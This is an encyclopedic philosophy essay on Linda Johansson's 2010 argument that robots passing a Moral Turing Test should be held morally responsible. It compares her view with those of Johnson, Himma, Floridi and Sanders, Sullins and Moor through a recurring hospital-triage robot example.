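# Linda Johansson's "The Functional Morality of Robots" and the criteria for moral agency in machines

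## Criteria for moral agency in machines before 2010

A moral agent is a being that can do right or wrong, not merely cause good or harm. A storm can cause harm, but it can't do wrong as an adult human can. In the decade before 2010, philosophers and computer scientists argued over whether a machine could ever be a moral agent and what it would need to become one. When the Swedish philosopher Linda Johansson joined the debate in 2010 with *The Functional Morality of Robots*, it already had two established sides and some proposals in between.

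Criteria for moral agency in machines describe what would have to be true of a machine for a decision to be its own. For example, a robot in an emergency department might have to choose between a man of seventy with chest pain and a girl of nine who is struggling to breathe when only one doctor is free. The robot reads their pulse, blood pressure and oxygen levels and sends the doctor to the girl. The man waits twenty minutes and dies. If a nurse had made that choice, his family could ask her why, and they might blame her or forgive her. With a robot, they would more likely turn to the hospital or the company that wrote the software.

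The family's anger also involves moral responsibility, which means that someone can deserve praise or blame for what they have done. Much of the disagreement depends on whether asking if the robot did wrong is the same as asking if it deserves blame.

Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, sort the positions into two camps. On the standard view, a moral agent needs rationality, free will or autonomy, and phenomenal consciousness, which means having experiences, so that there is something it is like to be that agent. On the functionalist view, the right behaviour and reactions are enough. What a defender of the standard view takes for outward signs of some inner capacity is, for the functionalist, all that moral agency requires. (There is also a general theory of mind called functionalism, which defines mental states by their causal role. That is a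 separate claim.)

### Mental states, freedom and consciousness

The American philosopher Deborah Johnson, in *Computer systems* (2006), took her conditions for moral agency from the philosophy of action, which tries to separate what people do from what merely happens in them or to them. An action starts with an internal state of the agent, made up of beliefs, desires and other intentional states (mental states that are about something). These must include what she calls an "intending to act". The internal state causes an outward event, such as a movement of the body, and the event has an effect in the world on someone whom it can help or harm. Because the beliefs, desires and intending together form a reason, we can explain an action by the agent's reasons as well as by its causes.

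Johnson grants that computers satisfy nearly all of this. The hospital robot's internal states cause a message to appear on the doctor's screen, she goes to one bed because of it, and the man in the other bed comes to harm. Johnson argues that the robot lacks the initial mental state, above all the intending to act. To show why this matters, she describes two men, John and Jack, who have identical beliefs and desires about a woman named Mary. Each has a gun within reach, but only John shoots. Their beliefs and desires cannot explain the difference, so Johnson attributes it to an intending that only John formed, which she traces to his freedom.

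Some machines are non-deterministic, and a defender of machine agency might argue that this gives them a kind of freedom. Johnson answers that we cannot know whether the unpredictability of, for example, a neural network resembles human freedom in the morally relevant respect, which she admits is mysterious in humans too. This uncertainty does not support her stronger conclusion that computer systems "are not and can never be" moral agents on their own, because if we cannot tell whether the two kinds of non-determinism are alike, we also cannot tell that they differ.

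Johnson's other argument, which concerns where machines come from, better supports her claim that they can never be moral agents. In one of her examples, a child steps on a landmine years after the war in which soldiers laid it. Nobody meant to kill this child, but the intentions of the designer and the soldiers explain why the mine was there and why it went off, so Johnson concludes that it is a mistake to treat the explosion as something the mine did independently. She says the same of a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, plants a worm in them and gets better at it with practice, because even its learning follows the way its programmers set it up to learn. In her view, designer, artifact and user act together, so the machine is a "moral entity", which is part of human moral action but never acts alone.

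Behdadi and Munthe call this the independence argument, according to which a designed and programmed machine is not the true source of its actions and so cannot be a moral agent. The argument would count against the hospital robot even if the robot had beliefs and desires. Tollon, in *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?*, objects that Johnson's notion of moral autonomy brings in the free will debate. We would have to settle whether humans have that kind of autonomy before denying it to machines, and that question looks close to intractable.

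Johnson does not name consciousness among her conditions, though Behdadi and Munthe read it into her requirement of beliefs and desires. The philosopher Kenneth Himma argued explicitly that moral agency requires consciousness in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* (2009). He defines a moral agent as a being that is accountable for its behaviour under moral standards, and he uses "accountable" and "morally responsible" interchangeably. Under this definition, every moral agent is open to praise and blame.

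Two capacities then make a moral agent. One is free choice, which requires at least being the direct cause of one's own behaviour. Someone injected with a drug that causes uncontrollable rage does not freely choose what they do next. The other is knowledge of right and wrong. For Himma, this means that the agent must form and use concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", and grasp basic principles, such as not deliberately hurting people who have done nothing to warrant it. It must also recognise the facts that make a principle relevant, and apply the principle correctly at least in the clearest cases. The hospital robot may not fail these last two requirements, since recognising that a low oxygen reading makes a rule relevant, and then applying the rule, is roughly what its makers would build it to do.

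Himma acknowledges that neither capacity explicitly involves consciousness, but he thinks both presuppose it, mainly because of the nature of accountability. He argues that praise, reward, censure and punishment are rational responses only to a being that can feel something like pride or shame. Scolding the robot over the dead man would therefore be senseless, however sophisticated its computations. Semler (2025) also attributes to him the claim that deliberation and understanding require consciousness, which would make consciousness necessary for knowing right from wrong as well. According to Behdadi and Munthe, Himma allows that a machine could be conscious if it were sophisticated enough and similar enough to a human being, so his view, unlike Johnson's, does not permanently exclude machines from moral agency.

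One might object that people also censure each other to change what they do next, and that a machine can change under correction without feeling shame. A defender of Himma would call that training or repair rather than blame. This seems right, but Himma's argument gets from blame to agency only because he defines a moral agent as a being that can answer for what it does.

### Agency without a mind

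In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed a "mind-less morality", in which something can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility.

Floridi and Sanders' main tool is the level of abstraction, the set of observable features used to describe a system. For example, a car's owner might talk about its garage and anti-theft device, a mechanic about its engine and worn leather, and an insurer about its running costs and market value. Each description is correct but omits things the others include. Floridi and Sanders hold that the question "is this an agent?" has no answer until someone specifies which features they are considering.

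Once they have chosen a level, they look for three features. A system is interactive if it responds to a stimulus by changing its state. It is autonomous if it can also change its state without a stimulus, which requires far less than free will. It is adaptable if it can change the rules by which its state changes, so that it appears to an observer to learn from experience.

Their best illustration is Menace, a noughts-and-crosses machine that the computer scientist Donald Michie made out of matchboxes. Each position in the game has its own box, and the coloured beads inside stand for the possible moves. The operator draws a bead at random to choose the move. After a loss he removes the beads that led to it, and after a win he adds more of the ones that worked. Somebody who watches a single game sees no learning, but over a whole tournament she sees the play improve, so at that level Menace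 is adaptable and counts as an agent. If she then looks inside the boxes, she sees beads going in and out under one fixed rule, and at that level Menace is not adaptable. By the same reasoning, the hospital robot could be an agent to the nurses but not to its programmers. Floridi and Sanders accept this, but say it does not make the matter arbitrary, since some levels suit a given purpose better than others.

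For them, an agent is a *moral* agent if it can act in ways that cause moral good or evil. They imagine two agents, H and W, attending a hospital patient. Both take in information about her, choose among treatments and revise their procedures in light of past results. H kills her and W cures her. One is human and the other artificial, but we cannot tell which is which at this level of description. So if one is a moral agent, the other is too. The argument works only if the description leaves out nothing that matters to morality, which a defender of the standard view denies.

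Good and evil are then defined by a threshold. A function *f* turns the values of the observable features at the chosen level into a single number, and people agree in advance on a tolerance *T*. The agent is morally good if *f* never exceeds *T*, and evil if any of its actions pushes *f* above *T*. For an email filter, *f* might be the percentage of messages it sorts wrongly. For the hospital robot, *f* might be the longest time that any patient in danger of death has to wait. If *T* is five minutes, the man's twenty-minute wait makes the robot evil, whatever its motives. Humans make all the ethical judgements when they choose *f* and *T*.

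Floridi and Sanders separate accountability from responsibility, which lets them call a robot evil without blaming it. An agent is accountable for a morally good or bad outcome if it is the source of that outcome. To be responsible as well, it must have had the right intentional states. Oedipus killed his father and married his mother despite doing everything he could to avoid it. He was accountable because he was the source of the evil, but he was not to blame. A search-and-rescue dog that finds a missing child is the source of something good, though to the dog the search is a game. People can modify, disconnect or delete machines that do evil without doing so as punishment.

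Himma's use of "accountable" includes being open to blame, which Floridi and Sanders explicitly exclude from theirs. Behdadi and Munthe complain that confusion over key concepts leaves it unclear whether opponents in this debate are addressing the same question. The complaint is fair here, since Himma could agree that the hospital robot was the source of a bad outcome, and Floridi and Sanders agree with him that it would be silly to scold it.

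The remaining disagreement is about the people behind the machine. Johnson does not object to levels of abstraction as such, but she holds that any level which separates a machine's behaviour from the humans who design and use it is irrelevant to the question of moral agency. She and Miller made this argument in *Un-making artificial moral agents* (2008), a direct reply to Floridi and Sanders. As Tollon recounts it, a traffic light and a police officer directing traffic perform the same task but are not morally the same, so morality does not reduce to function. In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf argued that the designer of a program that rewrites itself remains responsible for it, even if her original intentions are no longer visible at any level, because the limits she set did much to steer how the program changed.

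Floridi and Sanders answered part of this in the original paper. Software comes out of teams, management decisions, bought-in components and years of maintenance, so the search for one human author may fail even when the program that did the damage is easy to identify. This is persuasive in practice. It is also compatible with what Grodzinsky and her colleagues say, since a designer can be responsible for an outcome that the machine produced. The traffic light example is harder to answer. An ordinary traffic light fails the test because it does not adapt. One that learned from the flow of cars would pass, but it is hard to believe that learning would make it more like the officer in the way that matters to Johnson and Miller.

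Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, builds on Floridi and Sanders but requires more. He argues that a robot is a moral agent, whether or not it is a person, if at a reasonable level of abstraction it is significantly autonomous, its behaviour is intentional, and it is in a position of responsibility.

He reads each question weakly. He uses "autonomy" in the engineering sense, meaning that no other agent directly controls the machine. This excludes remote-controlled robots such as the Mars rovers but includes bacteria, so he does not treat autonomy as enough. Behaviour is intentional if it is so complex that we have to fall back on describing it, in everyday terms, as intended to do good or harm. It has to look deliberate, but nobody has to show that it is. A robot is in a position of responsibility if we can make sense of its behaviour only by supposing that it believes it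 has a duty to somebody, and this belief may be "merely apparent". Responsibility in this sense is the kind that comes with a job, which is quite different from deserving blame.

Sullins's example is a robot that cares for the elderly, and the hospital robot is similar. No one is steering it. The family may be able to explain its choice only by saying that it was trying to save the child who was in more danger, and that its task was to look after patients. An engineer with the log files has another explanation and does not have to accept the family's. Sullins answers that the relevant level is the one at which the parties deal with each other, which favours the family's explanation. He did not think that any robot of 2006 could fill a nurse's role in this full sense, but he was willing to call even the modest ones moral agents "of a sort".

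Sullins gives the most attention to an objection from Selmer Bringsjord, whose laboratory had a robot named PERI that could either hold on to a globe or drop it, where dropping it represented doing something bad. Bringsjord argues that PERI never chooses, because its actions are determined by its program, or by chance if the programmers add a random element. Sullins replies that human beliefs and goals come from culture, upbringing and brain chemistry, so if Bringsjord is right, there are no human moral agents either. He calls the demand for robust free will a red herring.

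This is a decent reply to anyone who applies the demand only to robots, and it also counts against Johnson's independence argument. But it does not show that the weak readings are sufficient. Johnson complains that speaking "as if" a computer had mental states stretches the word "mental", which blurs the idea of moral agency when it should clarify it. This complaint fits the weak readings well. Sullins's best answer is that nobody can prove intentionality in the strongest sense for humans either.

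### Ethical competence without full agency

James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, thought that work on ethical robots could go ahead before much of this was settled. His *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007) distinguishes four kinds of ethical agent, a scheme he had published in 2006.

| Kind | What makes it one | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical impact agent | Its actions have ethical consequences, intended or not | A watch that gets its owner to appointments on time |
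| Implicit ethical agent | Its designers have built ethical considerations, usually safety or security, into it | A cash machine that pays out the right amount |
| Explicit ethical agent | It identifies and processes ethical information in varied situations, and works out a resolution when principles conflict | Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, which consult laws before acting |
| Full ethical agent | It makes ethical judgements and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will | A normal adult human |

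The hospital robot is at least an ethical impact agent. If it ranks patients by a fixed cut-off in their oxygen levels, it is an implicit ethical agent. To be an explicit ethical agent, it would have to weigh, for example, the girl's greater danger against the man's earlier arrival, and make similar judgments in cases that nobody had listed for it. Moor describes such a machine as acting from ethical principles, whereas a cash machine only acts according to them.

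The line between explicit and full agents, by contrast, depends on metaphysical features that only full agents have. Moor writes in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), a later and more popular version of his account, that both kinds make ethical judgements about a wide variety of situations. A robot could in principle match a good nurse decision for decision and still not be a full ethical agent. Moor recommends aiming for explicit agents, which are interesting enough to be worth building but not so sophisticated that they might never exist.

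This lets Moor treat competence as something to test. One can compare a robot's decisions with human decisions, but because people disagree about which decision is correct, it is better to ask the robot for its justifications and assess those. If they are as persuasive as a good human decision-maker's, that is evidence that the robot is competent in that area. For such purposes Moor borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting and explaining a system by treating it as though it had beliefs and desires, whether or not one thinks it has any. He suggests that robots might one day do triage after a disaster like Hurricane Katrina more competently and fairly than people, but adds that competence does not settle whether we should hand a decision over to a robot.

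Moor argues that a machine can do ethics without consciousness, just as a chess program can play chess without it. What matters is that the program gets the necessary information and processes it well. He makes a similar argument about free will, and asks why robots built to resist temptation should not be more like angels than we are.

Moor's analogy with chess programs holds for part of what people want from an ethical agent. A robot's inner life matters about as little as a chess program's when the question is whether the right patient gets the doctor first. But the rules of chess define winning, and a move can be good without anyone deserving anything for it. Himma required consciousness because of what it takes to deserve praise or blame, which the analogy does not address. Moor does not need it to, since he never says that explicit agents deserve either. He thought the most serious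 objection was probably that computers lacked common sense. He replied that a robot in a limited setting such as disaster relief might do well enough without much of it, which was a judgement about the machines of 2007.

His view of responsibility is close to that of Floridi and Sanders. We could hold an explicit ethical agent causally responsible for what it did and then repair it so that it acts better. But if the dead man's family wanted someone to blame, they would still have to look among the people who built the robot, bought it and put it on the night shift.

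## Johansson's argument of 2010

In *The Functional Morality of Robots* (2010), Linda Johansson argued that we should hold a robot morally responsible for its actions if it passes a moral version of the Turing Test, because we rely on the same kind of evidence when we hold each other responsible.

In 2010 Johansson was at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. She included the essay in her licentiate thesis (a Swedish degree below the doctorate), *Robots and Moral Agency* (2011), alongside another on the use of unmanned aircraft in war. The thesis abstract instead concludes that we should consider robots that pass the test to be moral agents. For Himma the two conclusions are equivalent. Floridi and Sanders, however, could agree that a robot is a moral agent and still refuse to blame it, so the 2010 wording commits Johansson to more than the abstract does.

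### The Moral Turing Test

In the test Alan Turing described in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine, both out of sight, and tries to work out which is which. The machine passes if judges can't reliably tell. Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser adapted this test in *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent* (2000) by limiting the conversation to morality. The machine counts as a moral agent by this criterion if judges identify it no more often than they would by guessing.

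The test is attractive because nobody has to settle which moral theory is true. Ethicists disagree about the right answers, so there is no agreed standard for marking a machine's replies, but a judge can still compare them with a person's. The judge might ask both respondents whether they would send the only doctor to the girl or to the man, then whether it matters that the man arrived an hour earlier, or that the girl's father has been shouting at the staff.

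Allen, Varner and Zinser saw that this version relies heavily on conversation, though someone who judges actions purely by their consequences will not much care how well the agent explains itself. So they considered a version in which the judge reads pairs of descriptions of real, morally significant actions, one by a human and one by a machine, with all identifying details removed. But the judge might then identify the machine because it consistently acts better than the human, and the machine would fail for that reason.

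Their remedy was the comparative Moral Turing Test, in which the judge says which of the two agents is less moral instead of trying to identify the machine. The machine passes if she doesn't choose it as the less moral one more often than the human. A triage robot that always went to the patient in most danger would stand out among tired nurses on a night shift. This would count against it in the original test but not in the comparative one.

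Even so, the standard may be too low. Humans do wrong fairly often, and Allen, Varner and Zinser doubted that human-like performance would be acceptable in a machine. In *Issues in robot ethics seen through the lens of a moral Turing test*, Gerdes and Øhrstrøm (2015) say that robots should outperform humans. They see the comparative test as a way to assess risk while engineers are designing a robot. An overall tally is a crude measure of that risk, since a robot could score well despite making a terrible decision.

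Johansson uses the test to decide whether a robot can be held responsible for what it does, rather than whether it will behave well, which is what an engineer wants to know. The comparative test suits this purpose poorly, because people who behave badly can usually be held responsible for it. A robot that understood triage as well as any nurse but chose callously would fail, and so would escape blame because it had acted worse than a human. The original test suits her purpose better because it lets judges hear the robot's reasons.

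It also makes one common worry less damaging to her. A psychopath might talk fluently about right and wrong and pass easily, so passing does not show that a machine is good or safe to have around. But Johansson doesn't need it to be good. (Philosophers do disagree about how far psychopaths are responsible for what they do, so the worry doesn't vanish altogether.)

### The steps of the argument

Johansson gives the main claims in her abstract. The following is a reconstruction from it, in which the fourth and fifth steps are additions that the argument seems to need:

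1. We should use the same criteria for robots as for humans when we ascribe moral responsibility.
2. With humans, we look at their behaviour and listen to the reasons they give for their judgements, in order to determine that they understood the situation properly.
3. Nobody can decide who has semantic understanding of a moral situation and who has only syntactic understanding.
4. So we cannot demand proof of semantic understanding from a robot, since no human could supply it either.
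5. A robot that passes the Moral Turing Test shows, through its behaviour and reasons, what we accept from humans as enough.
6. So we should hold a robot that passes morally responsible for its actions.

The conclusion states a sufficient condition, so a robot that fails to meet it, perhaps because it is bad at small talk, might still be responsible on other grounds.

Johansson's description of how we judge humans is mostly right, but it covers more than the test does. A ward sister who decides that a new nurse understands triage has usually watched her work for months. She has seen whether the nurse does what she says she would do, and how she works when she is tired or nobody is checking. Even a long typed conversation contains little of this. Johansson could ask for a longer test that includes conduct, which would be closer to her description but much harder to pass.

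### Syntactic and semantic understanding

The distinction between syntactic and semantic understanding in this debate comes from the American philosopher John Searle. Syntax concerns the form of symbols and the rules for arranging them, and semantics concerns what they mean. Searle's Chinese room, from *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), is a thought experiment about someone who can follow rules for arranging symbols without understanding what the symbols mean.

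Searle argues that a computer could pass the Turing Test and still understand nothing because, in a line that Gerdes and Øhrstrøm quote, "Simulation is not duplication and syntax is not semantics". He imagines a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a closed room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in slips of paper covered in Chinese characters. The man finds the same shapes in the book, follows the instructions, copies out other shapes and passes them back. The rules are so good that the people outside take his replies for those of a native speaker, but he has no idea what the slips are about. Searle argues that a computer running a program is in the same position.

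The Chinese room can easily be adapted to a moral case. The dead man's daughter writes in Chinese, "Why did you leave my father?" The man in the room looks up the shapes and copies out a reply saying that the girl was closer to death, that the choice was hard, and that he is sorry. The daughter may find the reply thoughtful, but the man doesn't know that anyone has died and hasn't considered her father.

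Searle meant the story to show that someone can pass as understanding without actually understanding. Johansson takes up this distinction and focuses on the daughter's position. From outside the room, the daughter can't tell whether the writer understood her, and she couldn't tell with a nurse who sent the same words either.

A critic will say that the daughter could open the door. Engineers can read a robot's program and log files, so they know more than she does, but it isn't obvious that this helps them. If a surgeon opened the nurse's skull, he would find cells passing signals to one another, none of which understands triage. Some of Searle's opponents argued similarly that the man is only one part of the room and that the understanding may belong to the whole system. Searle replied that if the man memorised the rule book and worked outdoors, he would be the whole system and would still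 understand no Chinese. Philosophers have not agreed on who was right, which gives some support to Johansson's claim that nobody can decide.

### A transferred mind and robotic aliens

Johansson supports the argument with two examples, the transfer of a human mind into a computer and aliens who are actually robots. Her abstract only names them, so the details here are a reconstruction.

Suppose that a triage nurse is dying, and engineers transfer her mind into the hospital's computer. She goes back to work. She remembers her training, recognises her colleagues, argues about difficult cases as she always did, and sends the doctor to the girl for the reasons she would have given before. If a family could have blamed her for a decision before the transfer, it is hard to see why they couldn't blame her now. The example is a reply to the claim that a robot can't be responsible simply because it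 is a computer, since that claim would mean the nurse isn't responsible either.

A follower of Searle can deny that the nurse's mind is in the machine. Searle remarked that a computer simulation of a storm won't leave anyone wet, and on his view a simulation of her brain would produce her words without her understanding. The example stipulates that her mind has moved to the machine, which he thinks running a program could never achieve.

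Someone can accept the transfer and still reject the conclusion about the test. By stipulation, the transferred nurse has a mind, so we hold her responsible without needing to test her. The example may therefore show that a computer *could* be responsible without showing that a good performance is enough to establish that it is. It also mostly doesn't answer Johnson's worry about origins, because the nurse acquired her values over forty years of living and no programmer chose them for her.

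The alien example concerns origin more directly. Visitors from another planet settle on Earth, where they trade with us, make promises and argue with us about fairness. When one of them cheats a business partner, we blame him. Years later a doctor operates on him and finds circuits, and all the visitors turn out to be robots. If he still seems to deserve the blame, then neither a robot's material nor the fact that it was built can disqualify it from moral agency.

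Behdadi and Munthe list Johansson and Sullins among the philosophers who argue that a condition excluding machines because they are designed will fail to separate them from humans. Johnson could reply that parents don't specify what a child will do the way a programmer sets a cut-off for oxygen levels. That reply weakens as robots learn more of their behaviour and their makers specify less of it.

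A critic can still say that the discovery about the aliens might rightly change our minds. A woman who has exchanged letters with a friend for years and then learns that a program wrote his half may reasonably conclude that she was mistaken about him from the start. Perhaps we were mistaken about the aliens in the same way. The alien example relies on a feeling that we weren't, and people who don't share that feeling have no reason to be persuaded by it.

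The story also leaves out the designers. If we learned that a company on the home planet had built the visitors to cheat in trade negotiations, we would direct much of our anger at the company, as Johnson blames the people who designed and laid a landmine rather than the landmine. We might still blame the visitors too, as we blame an employee who carries out a dishonest order. But the example is more persuasive when the visitors' makers are unknown, and the hospital robot's makers are easy to contact.

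### From "we cannot tell" to "we should hold it responsible"

Both examples work fairly well against people who rule robots out as moral agents because of what they are made of or where they came from. They give less support to the step from not knowing whether a robot understands anything to holding it responsible, which is the weakest part of the argument. We could suspend judgement instead.

Turing faced a similar question in 1950, when he considered the objection that a machine might write a sonnet without feeling anything. He replied that the only way to be certain a machine thinks is to be the machine, and that the same is true of other people. Instead of arguing about whether other people think, we usually follow what he called a polite convention that everyone does. Johansson in effect extends this convention to responsibility, where a mistake matters more than wrongly crediting a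 machine with thought. If we wrongly blame a machine for a death, the victim's family may direct their anger at something that never understood the choice, and the people who did understand it may find it easier to avoid the family's questions.

When critics told Searle that we know other people's minds only by their behaviour, he replied that the issue was what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. Parthemore and Whitby, in *When is any agent a moral agent?*, similarly separate the preconditions for being a moral agent from how one should attribute moral agency. Johansson's premises are about attributing moral agency. They show at most that we would be treating like cases alike if we blamed the robot, which could still have no mind.

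The cases of humans and robots may not be alike, either. "Nobody can decide" might mean that nobody can be certain. That is true of both, but we could still have much better evidence about humans than about robots. I know that I understand things, and other people have brains like mine, grew up much as I did and behave as I do. A robot that passes the test shares only the behaviour. If "nobody can decide" instead means that we have no good evidence either way, the claim is false about ordinary adults.

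Johansson could answer that her examples have already shown that brains and upbringing don't matter. But something can be evidence without being a requirement. Even if the transferred nurse proves that a mind doesn't need a brain, a brain can still be a good reason to expect a mind. In the same way, a uniform in a hospital corridor is a good reason to think that someone is a doctor, even though a doctor doesn't need one and wearing one doesn't make anybody a doctor.

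Another difficulty arises if engineers build a robot specifically to pass the test. A nurse's apology is some evidence of regret because regret is a common cause of apologies. If a company has trained its robot to produce convincing apologies, the training already explains them, so they are weaker evidence of anything else going on inside the robot. They aren't worthless, since parents also coach children to say sorry before they mean it. But the difficulty suggests that we should look, as parents generally do, at how the robot behaves afterwards, when it has nothing to gain from sounding sorry.

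Gerdes and Øhrstrøm share Johansson's starting point. They write that, from an engineer's perspective, "performance is all we have access to" in judging humans and robots alike. But they draw a much more modest conclusion, that engineers should look for ways to measure whether a robot simulates moral behaviour satisfactorily. They regard passing such a test as an early step towards an artificial moral agent.

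They rely on the computer scientist Drew McDermott's distinction between ethical reasoning and ethical decision-making. Someone who reasons ethically works out what ought to happen. Someone who makes an ethical decision also has interests that may conflict with what they ought to do, and is free to follow those interests. A robot can pass the test with only a *representation* of what it means to act freely. So even if the test could reveal understanding, it might not show whether the robot had any real alternative. This gap is serious because Johansson's argument, as she summarises it, is almost entirely about understanding, and we often excuse people who understood perfectly well. Himma's man with the rage drug in his veins might discuss the wrongness of assault very sensibly the next morning. Passing the test can at best establish a general capacity, and whether a robot is to blame for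 a particular death depends on what it knew and could do at the time.

A defender of Johansson might use the ethical argument from caution that Behdadi and Munthe add to hers: it is better to include some entities that are not moral agents than to exclude some that are. This is appealing if inclusion means listening to someone's reasons or letting them take part in decisions, but less so if it means blaming them. In a criminal trial, doubt about the defendant's intent counts in the defendant's favour. The same principle suggests that we shouldn't punish a robot if we are unsure whether it understood what it was doing.

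Johansson could point out that courts also presume an adult defendant to be sane until evidence shows otherwise. Perhaps a robot that passes the test should likewise be presumed responsible, so that anyone who disagrees has to give a reason beyond "it's a machine". This is a sensible reading of her argument, but it is weaker than her conclusion because a critic could still cite reasons such as the robot's training or its lack of any temptation.

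### Four verdicts on the hospital robot

So far the hospital robot has only ranked patients and sent a message to the doctor. It has given no reasons, so Johansson would not yet have grounds for holding it responsible. The table shows what each account implies about the robot, including what it would have to do to satisfy the more demanding accounts.

| Account | What counts | Verdict on the robot | After the man's death |
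|---|---|---|---|
| Floridi and Sanders | Observable interaction, autonomy and adaptation, with good or bad effects | A moral agent to nurses who see it learn | It is accountable as a source of evil, but not to blame; people can modify or delete it |
| Sullins | Autonomy, apparent intention and apparent duty to others | A moral agent if the staff can make sense of it only as trying to care for patients | It shares responsibility with the people behind it |
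| Moor | Handling of ethical information, with justifications as evidence of competence | Implicit agent if it applies a fixed cut-off, explicit agent if it weighs conflicting principles | It is causally responsible; people should repair it |
| Johansson | Behaviour and reasons good enough to pass the Moral Turing Test | No case for responsibility yet; responsible if it passes | If it passes, it can deserve blame |

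Some of the disagreement arises because the accounts have different purposes. Moor asks which robots are worth building and trusting with a task, so he does not need to address blame. Floridi and Sanders want to identify the source of a bad outcome even when no human intended it. Their test is the easiest for the hospital robot to pass because it does not require the robot to explain its actions.

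Sullins is closer to Johansson than the other two. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, he compares autonomous robots to service dogs and holds that they share moral responsibility with their programmers. In his 2006 paper, he also holds that a robot that meets his three conditions will have moral rights as well as responsibilities. But he lets observers infer a robot's sense of duty from its behaviour, whereas Johansson also wants it to give its reasons. A robot that cared devotedly for its patients but never explained its actions could therefore meet his conditions while giving Johansson no reasons to assess.

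Johansson contrasts most sharply with Floridi and Sanders because they begin from nearly the same observation. Floridi and Sanders drop mental states from the definition of agency because requiring them would demand privileged access to an agent's mind, which we can't count on having. Johansson keeps the ordinary idea that a responsible agent has to understand what it is doing, but changes what we may accept as evidence of understanding. This lets her argue that a machine can be blamed for what it does, whereas Floridi and Sanders argue only that it can be accountable.

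Floridi and Sanders say, in a passage quoted by Behdadi and Munthe, that we do not blame artificial agents because such agents "lack a psychological component". But if nobody has privileged access to an agent's mental states, it is hard to see how they can be so sure that a machine has none. They could reply that they meant the machines of 2004, which hardly anyone thought might have mental states. They would still need a further reason to withhold blame from a robot that could discuss the night's decisions with the man's daughter as well as a good nurse could, and Johansson's argument makes it harder for them to leave that reason unstated.

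## Johansson's later work and the critics, 2011 to 2020

Johansson returned to moral agency in her doctoral thesis, *Autonomous Systems in Society and War* (2013), which she also wrote at the Royal Institute of Technology (KTH). One of its seven papers discusses consciousness and another discusses free will, both of which the standard view requires for moral agency. The rest concern military robots, care robots and ways of coping with disruptive technology.

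The paper on consciousness stays close to her 2010 position. Johansson calls her approach "functionalistic" and suggests that we should consider robots agents if they can behave like agents in a Moral Turing Test. The paper on free will addresses a new question, because her earlier argument was about whether a robot understands what it is doing and left open whether it could have done anything else.

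### Free will as a court understands it

Johansson asks whether robots can have free will in the sense that we assume humans have it when we hold them responsible in court. A judge asks whether someone threatened the defendant, whether he was sleepwalking, or whether an illness stopped him from knowing or controlling what he did. If none of these is true, he acted freely enough for the court to convict him, and the judge doesn't ask whether the laws of physics settled his decision before he was born. With this standard, as with her earlier one for understanding, Johansson asks no more of robots than we ask of each other. Johnson, by contrast, traced human responsibility to a freedom that she admitted was mysterious.

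Johansson concludes that autonomy with respect to norms is crucial for the agency of robots. This could mean that a robot can recognise a norm and follow or break it for reasons of its own, or, more demandingly, that it can judge the norms themselves and reject the bad ones. Suppose a manager tells the hospital robot to send the doctor to private patients first. A robot with neither kind of autonomy reorders the queue. A robot with the modest kind notices that the instruction conflicts with the norm of treating the most endangered patient first, and chooses which to follow. A robot with the demanding kind might decide that the manager's rule is indefensible and refuse to apply it to anyone.

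The modest kind fits the comparison with a court better, since a thief can be guilty without ever having thought about the justice of property law. But even this kind requires more than the engineering sense of "autonomy" that Sullins used.

It also asks for more than a good performance in conversation. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm, who hold that a robot can pass a Moral Turing Test with only a representation of free choice, explain how engineers might build one. They use the work of the logician Arthur Prior, who pictured time as a line that branches wherever more than one future is open. Let *F*(1)*p* mean that *p* will be true one unit of time from now, let *M* mean "it is possible that", and let *N* mean "it is necessary that". If *g* stands for "the doctor is treating the girl", then before the robot sends its message:

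- *MF*(1)*g* and *MF*(1)¬*g* are both true, because the doctor may or may not go to her.
- *NF*(1)*g* and *NF*(1)¬*g* are both false, because neither future is settled.

Gerdes and Øhrstrøm then add an operator *O* for obligation and discuss principles that might connect it to the others. One is *OF*(*x*)*p* → *MF*(*x*)*p*, the Kantian principle that whatever we ought to bring about must be possible. A robot that reasoned this way could tell the dead man's daughter that it might have sent the doctor to her father, and that it had no duty to send one doctor to two beds at once. Both statements would be sensible, even if the robot's program had guaranteed that the girl would come first.

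To find out whether a robot has autonomy with respect to norms, a judge would therefore have to look at what it does as well as what it says. She could check whether it ever departs from a rule when it has good reason to, including in cases its makers hadn't prepared it for. This is still the sort of outward evidence a court uses, so Johansson could add it to her test without giving up her general approach.

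The condition is also relevant to her work on war. In KTH's *Future of robot warfare poses ethical questions*, a news item about the thesis, Johansson imagines an operator who controls two drones instead of one because it is cheaper. He is used to trusting the technology and has to decide very quickly, so he can easily leave the decision to the machine. She also asks whether robots, which don't risk their lives, have lost the right to kill human soldiers. In the thesis, she argues that largely replacing humans with robots would substantially undermine the justification for killing in war.

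If blame requires autonomy with respect to norms, a drone will usually not be to blame for a wrongful killing, even when its operator left the decision to it. Armies want weapons that follow the rules of engagement and have little reason to build one that can reject them. The people who built and deployed the drone would then remain responsible, which is what most critics of robot responsibility want.

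### Objections to a single test

Joel Parthemore and Blay Whitby object to any single pass mark for moral agency. In *When is any agent a moral agent?* they propose replacing litmus tests, such as the Moral Turing Test, with a way of mapping how far an agent's moral understanding extends. They argue in a companion paper, *Moral Agency, Moral Responsibility, and Artefacts* (2012), that a litmus test would be "grossly unethical" because people would draw far too many conclusions from a simple failure to pass it. They add that, as far as they know, nobody has seriously proposed a general test of this kind for humans. The companion paper criticizes the test that Allen, Varner and Zinser proposed, and doesn't cite Johansson.

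Johansson has a good reply to the worry about failure, because she claims only that passing the test is sufficient, not that it is necessary. But a hospital that had paid for the test would be tempted to treat a failure as final. The remark about humans is harder for her to answer, since she starts from the principle that robots and humans should face the same criteria, and we don't require nurses to pass a Moral Turing Test before we blame them for something.

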